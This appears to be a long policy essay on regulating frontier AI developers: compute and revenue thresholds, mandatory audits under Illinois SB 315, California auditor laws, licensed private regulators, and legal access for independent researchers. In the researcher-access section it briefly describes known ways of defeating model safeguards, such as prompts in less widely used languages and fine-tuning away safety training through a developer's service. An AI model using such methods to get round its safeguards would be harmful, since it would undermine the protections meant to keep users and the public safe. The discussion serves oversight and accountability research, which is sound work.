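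Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is just as well established. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model's training leaves out the compute used to train the large one. The first version of the RAISE Act addressed this with a lower cost threshold, but the amended act has no such provision. Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of that used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total, so companies can use fine-tuning to stay under the threshold mainly when they start from a model well below it.

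Honest developers can also disagree about how to count a model's total training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, to repeat a failed run, or to try a technique that brought no improvement. Companies once used about 99% of training compute in the first, general stage of training. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10% to 20% and that this share was rising, so these questions now affect more of the total. Two states with the same threshold could cover different models if they count compute differently.

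Deliberate avoidance remains a prediction. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that some companies will want to keep a model just under the threshold, and they consider whether a developer might split its spending among several legal entities, but they cite no case of either. GPT-5 is not good evidence of avoidance, because OpenAI released it in August 2025, before Newsom had signed SB 53, and using less compute also saves money. SB 53's affiliate rule prevents avoidance through a simple corporate split, but an investor without control could still sell the model and keep most of the revenue, leaving the developer below $500 million.

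### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude from these problems that the law should mainly cover companies. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and they would also consider a test based only on compute spending.

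They argue in part that many risks do not belong to any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. Hundreds of small models, each far below a compute threshold, might together do what one large model can. A duty on the company can cover all these risks. It also spares legislators from defining a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly modify and combine old ones. A covered company could disclose at regular intervals which dangerous capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, instead of publishing a report at each release.

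The paper adds that the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology, so the trigger would need fewer updates. A high trigger also exempts start-ups, which the paper says reduces regulatory pressure towards market concentration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection that companies could avoid the trigger through creative accounting. They reply that courts and regulators already look past corporate structures in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that a sham would be obvious in an industry with so few firms at the frontier. This seems right for deliberate evasion, but companies near the $1 billion mark could still honestly dispute whether the rule covers them, because the sample definition depends on whether a project has the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving a model broad, human-like abilities.

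They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good solution. Falling compute requirements also weaken their proposal more than they acknowledge. If the cost of a given capability falls sixfold a year, a project that takes $1 billion now will take about $28 million in two years. A spending trigger identifies the companies doing the newest work, which suits their main aim of learning about new risks early, but it gives no protection against older risks once the capabilities behind them become cheap to develop.

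Under a compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as a sensible intermediate step, a model's compute triggers duties for the whole company. California's SB 53 comes close to this, but it also uses revenue where they would use spending.

### When an exempt challenger builds a dangerous model

Any exemption for challengers is open to the objection that a small company's model could kill as many people as a large company's, and capabilities do spread quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* had put the general gap between open and closed models at four months. Open-weight developers are not necessarily exempt, but these gaps suggest that companies behind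 the leaders can acquire a dangerous capability within a year.

The delay before a less regulated challenger catches up has some value. If an incumbent reaches a capability first and has to report what it finds, others have some months to prepare. Six months may be enough to repair many software flaws, but it is much too short to build defences against a new pathogen. The delay gives no protection if the exempt challenger is itself at the frontier.

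California imposes more duties on larger developers, and its lower tier at least covers a company with little revenue and a very large model. But that tier requires no risk assessment, so the state may learn of a danger only when something goes wrong. It also starts at 10^26 operations, so a company that reaches the same capability with 2.8 × 10^24 has no duties under the law.

A capability trigger would impose the full duties on any model that proved able to do something dangerous, however much compute was used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this creates a perverse incentive not to test for dangerous abilities, since a developer that does may acquire obligations it could otherwise have avoided. Such abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A challenger would have to pay for the training run before knowing which rules applied to the resulting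 model.

All developers of general-purpose models could be given a small core of duties, perhaps a standard set of dangerous-capability tests, incident reports and a ban on false safety claims. Because everyone would have to test, no developer could gain by not looking for dangerous capabilities. If the core cost $100,000 a year, it would take 0.5% of revenue for the company with $20 million in revenue in the earlier example, compared with 10% for the $2 million duty. Supervision would be a bigger problem than cost. In 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, but it knew of at least 324 that were probably above 10^23. An agency can study a few dozen test reports closely, but with several hundred it would have to rely on spot checks or on automatic flags for worrying results.

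The objection is therefore strong against a complete exemption but much weaker against lighter duties that include testing before release. Such testing matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after an incident. California's legislators seem to have expected the problem. SB 53 mentions possible future risks from smaller systems and recommends further legislation, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

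### How each law updates its numbers

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report, according to the California Assembly's analysis. In the report, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider technological developments, the scientific literature, and national and international standards. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

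Only the legislature can act on the recommendations. If it passed a bill in 2027, the new thresholds would ordinarily apply from January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed the original law. In that time, compute requirements would fall about 12-fold if they fell threefold each year, and about 56-fold if they fell sixfold each year.

California considered a faster method in SB 1047. Committee amendments would have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of a covered model itself from 2027, according to the California Assembly's analysis. New York's RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That power may not extend to the thresholds, since an agency cannot normally change a number set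 by statute. Illinois copied California's numbers, so a change in one state could leave the other with outdated thresholds. Kumar and Manning note that in Europe the AI Office can raise or lower the compute threshold without a new act of parliament.

Lowering the compute threshold would burden challengers more in Europe than in California. If California lowered its threshold to match a 56-fold gain in efficiency, the new threshold would be about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, or roughly $2.5 million of training at the earlier prices. Many small developers would come under the law, but the revenue test would still exempt them from the expensive duties. The same change in Europe would impose full risk management on companies of almost any size, so the Commission has a reason to keep its threshold high even if models below it become dangerous.

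Kumar and Manning also examine a self-adjusting threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. They expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would give regulators a steady workload and exempt most challengers. It would depend on developers disclosing how much compute they use. The threshold would also rise as the frontier advanced, even if efficiency gains were making smaller models more dangerous. If one laboratory trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and rivals whose models fell below that level would be released from their duties.

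## Mandatory audits and evaluators inside the laboratories

A threshold determines which developers have safety duties, but someone still has to check whether developers fulfill them. Most frontier laws let a company write its own safety framework and report on its own compliance. In an independent audit, an outsider reports on compliance instead. An audit also adds a largely fixed cost and lets the auditor see the company's most valuable secrets, so its design affects competition as well as safety.

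The Illinois audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. It starts in 2028, so no developer has yet undergone an audit under an American frontier AI law.

### An Illinois audit from appointment to penalty

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The text of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. No public body approves the choice, so a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a more accommodating firm for the next.

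The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. But the developer may forbid note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises. The clause mentions materials but not models or staff, so an auditor who wanted to test a model or interview engineers might have to argue for that access.

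The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a settled meaning in accounting, where professional bodies have written detailed standards, but not yet in AI safety. The audit clause covers only the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use risk summaries and false statements. Separate sections deal with incident reports and whistleblowers, although the framework must also explain how the company responds to incidents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the act's obligations.

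The auditor therefore judges the developer mostly against its own promises. For example, a framework might commit the developer to asking each new model 20 questions about biological weapons. If the developer did so, the auditor would have to find it compliant, even if any competent biologist thought 20 questions were far too few. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the act calls only for recommendations about how the developer ensures compliance.

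The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It also lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators apparently expected officials to hold some, but no clause requires a company to hand one over.

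A bad audit finding has no automatic consequence. The attorney general can sue a developer that broke its own framework, but the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The act gives the state no power to withdraw the model from the market and sets no penalty for a careless auditor. Publicity may matter more than the fine. Customers and insurers can read the published report. The act creates no private right to sue, but it leaves other law intact, so an injured person could try to use the report in an ordinary negligence case.

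Some of these gaps may come from haste. The Senate adopted four amendments on May 21, 2026, and the House passed the bill six days later, according to LegiScan. Legislators did plan for the possibility that Congress or a federal agency creates audit and incident-reporting requirements at least as strict. Illinois could then let a developer comply by meeting the federal requirements instead, which would spare the developer a second audit.

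### California's rules for auditors

Legislators dropped the audit clauses from SB 53 and the RAISE Act but kept a disclosure rule. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that they used none.

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors. The first, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates an official designation for "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for expertise, methods and independence, and procedures for suspending an organisation that breaks them. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates but may not tie its fee to the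 result. No company has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the law as the first such AI safety law in the country.

The second law is a compulsory register. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The independence rules go well beyond those in Illinois:

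- Auditors may not examine systems or processes that they materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.
- An employee who had a significant role in the subject of the audit at the client during the previous 12 months may not work on it.
- The report must describe gaps in the evidence and anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess.

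Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. Legislators cut that rule, so an auditor can now take a job with a client right after giving it a favourable report.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its reporting and independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them. This avoids duplication, but it gives established accounting firms an advantage over specialist AI evaluators, who know more about the models.

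The two laws are poorly coordinated with the Illinois audit. The first Illinois audits can begin on the day California's criteria are due, a year before the register must open. Auditors who register are also asked which California laws they audit under, which suggests that the register does not cover an Illinois audit, even one done in San Francisco. California does not require audits of frontier developers, so for them the register will at first apply mainly to voluntary checks.

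### Europe, the White House accord and embedded evaluators

The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluation of individual models rather than an annual audit of the company. The developer appoints the evaluators and sends any of their available reports to the Commission's AI Office. The exceptions described earlier make this duty less certain than the Illinois one. A developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether its risks are acceptable.

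On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the agreement is voluntary. The accord gives regulators no penalty to impose if a signatory's auditor finds a serious problem.

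Seventeen days earlier, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access to a laboratory's systems and staff. He separately asked for an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could coordinate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the evaluator commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem during training that an annual auditor would find months later, if at all. But embedded evaluators work among the people they judge and depend on the company for continued access. Under a pledge, the company can also still decide who comes in, what they may publish and when they must leave.

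| Measure | Must a developer use an outsider? | What can follow a bad finding | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | A suit by the attorney general | Audits begin in 2028 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No, but it must disclose its use of evaluators | No specific consequence | SB 53 in force; RAISE from 2027 |
| SB 813 | No | A court may consider the audit in a lawsuit | Criteria due by 2028 |
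| AB 1405 | No; it regulates the auditors | None for the developer | Register due by 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it follows the code, with exceptions | Action by the Commission under the AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Only by voluntary promise | No legal penalty | Signed in September |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Only by voluntary promise | No legal penalty | Made in September |

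### Licensing private regulators

Auditors check rules that somebody else has written. A more ambitious idea is to let private bodies write the detailed rules too. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
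2. Private regulators devise ways of achieving it and apply for a licence.
3. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

Competition should push the regulators to find cheaper and better methods than a government agency would. The threat of losing a licence should stop them from competing by being lenient.

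Dean Ball, co-author of the entity-based proposal discussed earlier, put forward a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they harm) when customers misuse their models.

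SB 813 began close to Ball's design. Early versions let the attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models as safe. In one draft, certification gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists an organisation called Fathom as the source of the bill, which had already moved to independent verification organisations by January. Without the liability protection, developers have much less reason to volunteer for an audit.

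That change was probably good for challengers. Suppose certification costs $2 million and liability protection saves a company 0.5% of its revenue in expected legal costs. A firm with $20 billion in revenue would save $100 million, while one with $20 million would save only $100,000 and lose money by applying. Incumbents would therefore have bought protection that challengers had no financial reason to buy, and injured people would have borne the costs that incumbents avoided.

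### Too few clients, too few auditors

Both schemes need a reasonably large market, and frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Suppose that six developers spread their business evenly among a number of auditors. The share of its audit income that an auditor loses when one client leaves is the number of auditors divided by the number of developers:

| Auditors | Clients each | Income lost if one client leaves |
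|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 100% |

Each additional auditor makes all of them more afraid of offending a client, even though more suppliers normally make a market healthier. A single auditor depends least on its clients, but the government cannot withdraw that auditor's licence without leaving every developer unaudited, and a challenger has nowhere else to go if the auditor is slow, expensive or too close to the incumbents.

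*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of the same danger, which arises when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron suggests that auditors can fail even without that dependence. Its fees made up less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had thousands of other clients and still approved misleading accounts. An AI auditor with two clients would be under far more pressure.

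Clark and Hadfield's licence check also works only if the government can observe outcomes. The government can count commercial drone crashes, which are their example, but catastrophes caused by AI should be rare even under poor supervision. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient regulator's have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99^5) and the lenient one has a 90% chance (0.98^5). The government would most likely see two clean records, and developers would have good reason to prefer the lenient regulator. In Ball's scheme, they would also receive legal protection for their choice.

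The usual remedies weaken the link between auditor and client. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for staff who move between laboratories and auditors. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has inspected the auditors of listed American companies since the Enron scandal. They consider research into alternative ways of paying auditors urgent.

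Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the act. With a change in the law, the state could collect audit fees the same way, appoint the auditors itself and rotate them. An auditor could then report problems without losing the client. But the state would need officials who can recognise a competent auditor, and politicians would gain some influence over which auditor examines which company. Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditing partly because it avoids concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution.

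### Cost, secrets and shared investors

Audit costs depend mostly on time and access. Suppose that one auditor costs roughly $400,000 a year, including overheads. Five auditors working for six weeks would cost about $230,000, or 1.2% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million a year. Ten auditors working for six months would cost $2 million, the same as the hypothetical duty in the earlier fixed-cost example. Small companies would not have to pay either amount under the Illinois revenue threshold.

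The exemption may protect challengers less than it appears to. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for systems used in defence and health, and they expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. If large customers also require audits, a challenger exempt by law will still need one to sell to them. Still, an audit could help an unknown company more than a famous one, because customers who don't know the company can rely on the auditor's reputation.

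A growing company also has to find an auditor within the 90 days Illinois allows, and by then the incumbents may have booked the few competent teams. The act does not excuse a developer that cannot find one. The European code does, which helps challengers but also excuses incumbents. A better rule would let a first-time developer postpone its audit for a fixed period if it could prove it had searched for an auditor.

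Auditors who work for several laboratories learn things that each laboratory would like to know about the others. Brundage and colleagues count this as a benefit, because auditors can carry good safety practices from one developer to another. A challenger would gain most from that. But the knowledge that makes a model safe is closely related to the knowledge that makes it capable, and an auditor cannot forget one company's training methods when it works for the next. Strict confidentiality also causes problems, because an auditor who may not copy documents will struggle to defend its conclusions later. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, so if California ever adopted an audit duty with Illinois's secrecy rules, those rules would conflict with the requirement to keep evidence.

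The problem is worse when rivals examine each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed the safety of each other's systems. Brundage and colleagues count this among the promising early developments, but it carries the risk of mutual leniency that Vipra and Korinek described. SB 315 does not list competitors among the disqualifying interests, though its requirement that the audit be "independent" presumably excludes them.

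Shared investors are harder to exclude. Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it does not forbid a third party from owning part of both. Suppose an investment fund owns 10% of a laboratory worth $500 billion and 20% of an auditor worth $100 million. If a critical report cut the laboratory's value by 1%, the fund would lose $500 million, 25 times the value of its stake in the auditor. California's wording also covers any other interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Illinois requires privately held large developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of them, but it does not require a similar list from auditors.

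### Whether auditors can verify safety

Technology companies object that nobody yet knows how to verify that a frontier model is safe, so a compulsory audit would produce little more than paperwork. Current practice partly supports this objection. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had no better access to a model than ordinary users. They worked under confidential contracts, and companies seldom repeated the evaluations when they updated a system. Standard tests are also unreliable if a model has seen the answers in training.

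A compliance audit avoids much of this difficulty. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release and how many employees can reach the model weights, all without a theory of machine intelligence. Auditors in other industries answer such questions routinely. This is a good defence of SB 315, but it also means that readers will learn little from a clean report about whether the company's tests were good enough.

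Brundage and colleagues offer a fuller reply. They accept that auditors cannot yet provide strong assurance and propose that every audit state how much it does provide, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters switched off; some internal documents | Possible now |
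| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, computing records, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | The full internals of all models, and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and decision-making, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

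The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. It cites an early example of level 1, in which METR, a research group that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Several of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that could gain business from compulsory audits, including Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. This is a reason to treat the readiness estimates with some caution. The paper acknowledges that at the two lower levels, an auditor can catch mistakes but is less likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive.

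The paper also warns that an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. The company may protect the public version of a model well while staff use a more powerful one with fewer restrictions, or it may guard its public service carefully but leave the weights exposed to theft. SB 315 handles this fairly well, since a framework must cover internal use and the protection of unreleased weights as well as public releases. It does worse on timing, because the Illinois report comes only once a year. Brundage and colleagues note that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and they want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

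Illinois does not set an assurance level. One auditor could spend three weeks reading policies and another six months examining logs and interviewing staff, and both could sign a report finding substantial compliance. Readers could tell the two audits apart only by the description of methods, if the developer had not redacted it. Requiring the report to state its assurance level on the first page would cost almost nothing and make it harder for a company to pass off a cursory audit as a thorough one.

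Few people will train as auditors while nobody has to hire them, which is a drawback of waiting for better methods. Illinois gave the market about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. The industry's objection would be much stronger against a law that required auditors to certify every release as safe, because they cannot yet establish that. Embedding evaluators in the laboratories might provide the long, deep access that the third level requires. The evaluators would still need the freedom to look where they chose and report what they found, which so far depends on the laboratories' goodwill.

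## Access and legal protection for independent researchers

An auditor under Illinois SB 315 checks whether a developer has kept its own commitments, while an independent researcher can ask whether those commitments were adequate. The researcher chooses the question, takes no fee from the developer and decides what to publish, but nobody is required to give the researcher access. The auditor has a contract and a statutory right to see documents. A university team usually has an ordinary customer account, which the developer can close.

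Outsiders using such accounts have still found many flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of examples. Researchers showed that safety training failed in less widely used languages, and that customers could remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's own paid service without the developer noticing.

### What each level of access can establish

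*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the categories of access that most later work uses. It takes three from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company built and released a model.

| Access | What the researcher gets | What the researcher can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers | That a model can give a dangerous answer, but not that it never will |
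| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely a rare answer is |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune it | Whether safety training hides a dangerous ability, and what inside the model produces a behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, help from staff | Whether a flaw comes from the data or the method, and whether the developer's own tests were sound |

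Black-box testing is weak partly because rare responses can take many attempts to find. Suppose a model responds to a prompt with a usable recipe for a toxin once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who tries the prompt 1,000 times has a 9.5% chance of seeing the recipe (1 − 0.9999^1,000), and needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. With grey-box access, a researcher who knows which answer to look for can calculate its probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

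One advantage of black-box access, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, is that the results show how the system actually behaves. Documents alone can describe a system that works differently in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also consider information and time. Their lowest level combines black-box access with minimal information, and their highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. They believe their three levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, which does not define those standards in detail. The categories are still unsettled. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access,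 while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access or a remote equivalent. A law that guaranteed researchers "grey-box access" without listing the tools would invite a dispute over what it covered.

Even invited evaluators currently get little access. The code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week or less. Brundage and colleagues found that access was still at the developer's discretion and that outsiders seldom saw a model more than a few weeks before launch. Uninvited researchers have to wait until release, when safety filters can hide what the model can do and usage limits can keep them from running enough tests.

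### Terms of service, suspended accounts and lawsuits

A researcher who tests whether a model will explain how to build a weapon has to ask it to, which the developer's terms of service usually forbid. Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. Developers also commonly forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop a competing model. That clause protects the developer from low-cost imitation, but it can also deter new competitors, as well as academics who train small models on a large one's outputs to study how flaws spread.

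Developers enforce these terms mainly by suspending accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing images. The evidence is informal, since Longpre and colleagues draw on conversations among colleagues and withhold most details to protect the researchers. They also acknowledge that enforcement was often lax. The evidence leaves out people who never started a project because they feared losing their account, so it cannot show how much research the terms have prevented.

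Two American statutes add the risk of a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or exceeds the access it has authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who only uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards. But OpenAI has already argued, in its defence against the New York Times's copyright suit, that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking.

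### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The company treats the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, waives copyright claims over circumvention, and suspends any conflicting terms of service for that research. Under a technical safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise research accounts, offers independent review of applications for access, and reinstates accounts suspended by mistake.

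Researchers must also stay within the systems the policy covers, leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They keep the details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company can fix them.

The legal promise deals well with criminals who claim to be researchers, because it depends on conduct. Anyone who uses a flaw to commit fraud has broken the conditions and loses the protection. The technical promise is harder to keep, since a company must decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of their access. For the most dangerous subjects, such as pathogens, advance approval seems much safer than relying on an appeal after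 a suspension.

Even if a company keeps its promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, those researchers can still be prosecuted or sued by someone else. The promise also offers little protection if the company alone decides who has acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to do in their 2024 policies.

Adoption has been partial. OpenAI extended its safe harbour for security research to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained ambiguous. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but much AI safety research falls outside that description. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on generative AI from section 1201, after the Copyright Office concluded that the obstacles came largely from the companies'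 control of their platforms. The EU's code of practice goes further than any American law. Developers that follow it promise to give some independent evaluators free access to released models and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly, though the developers still choose the evaluators. California, New York and Illinois protect employees who report dangers but give outsiders no comparable protection.

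In 2025 Longpre and a wider group of experts recommended standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. A challenger with a small safety team would gain most from these reports, provided that incumbents do not control who receives them.

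### How Article 40 works

All these promises are voluntary or leave the developer in charge of access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, makes access compulsory. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, and researchers apply to the company itself. Article 40(4) covers internal data such as moderation records and logs of what users were shown, as Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, explain. For these, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator decides:

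1. **Application:** The researcher applies to the coordinator where the company has its European base, usually Ireland, or to the coordinator in their own country, which gives a non-binding opinion.
2. **Vetting:** The deciding coordinator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses funding, can protect the data, needs what they request and will publish the results free of charge.
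3. **Decision:** This takes about 80 working days. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" and determines how the company must provide the data.
4. **Objection:** The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the two sides can use mediation.
5. **Delivery:** The company provides access under the agreed conditions. The coordinator can end it if the researcher stops meeting them, as a legal briefing on Mondaq notes.
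6. **Appeal:** A rejected applicant can challenge the decision under the law of the deciding coordinator's country.

The vetted route opened on October 28, 2025. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a three-person team's application that day for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had worked on a pilot project on how to implement Article 40. The Irish coordinator rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of seven conditions. All three worked full time at Dutch universities, but they had not proved that they qualified as researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had also said too little about their commercial independence. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator, but they conclude that applicants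 need their university's lawyers, data-protection officers and security staff from the beginning.

Few other applicants have done better. The coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none in mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). But earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google. The two accounts conflict, unless AlgorithmWatch had only begun the process. Either way, vetted access had produced almost no research after ten months.

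The route for public data has a stronger record, mostly because researchers and the Commission worked to enforce it. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) reports that the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures in researcher access. X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. According to the German-language article *Digital Services Act*, the Commission also decided that a company may not use its terms of service to ban all automated collection of public data, and that taking more than two months over a request is undue delay. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access before Hungary's elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) points out that the ruling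 lets researchers sue in the country where they are based. Democracy Reporting International had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to go to court.

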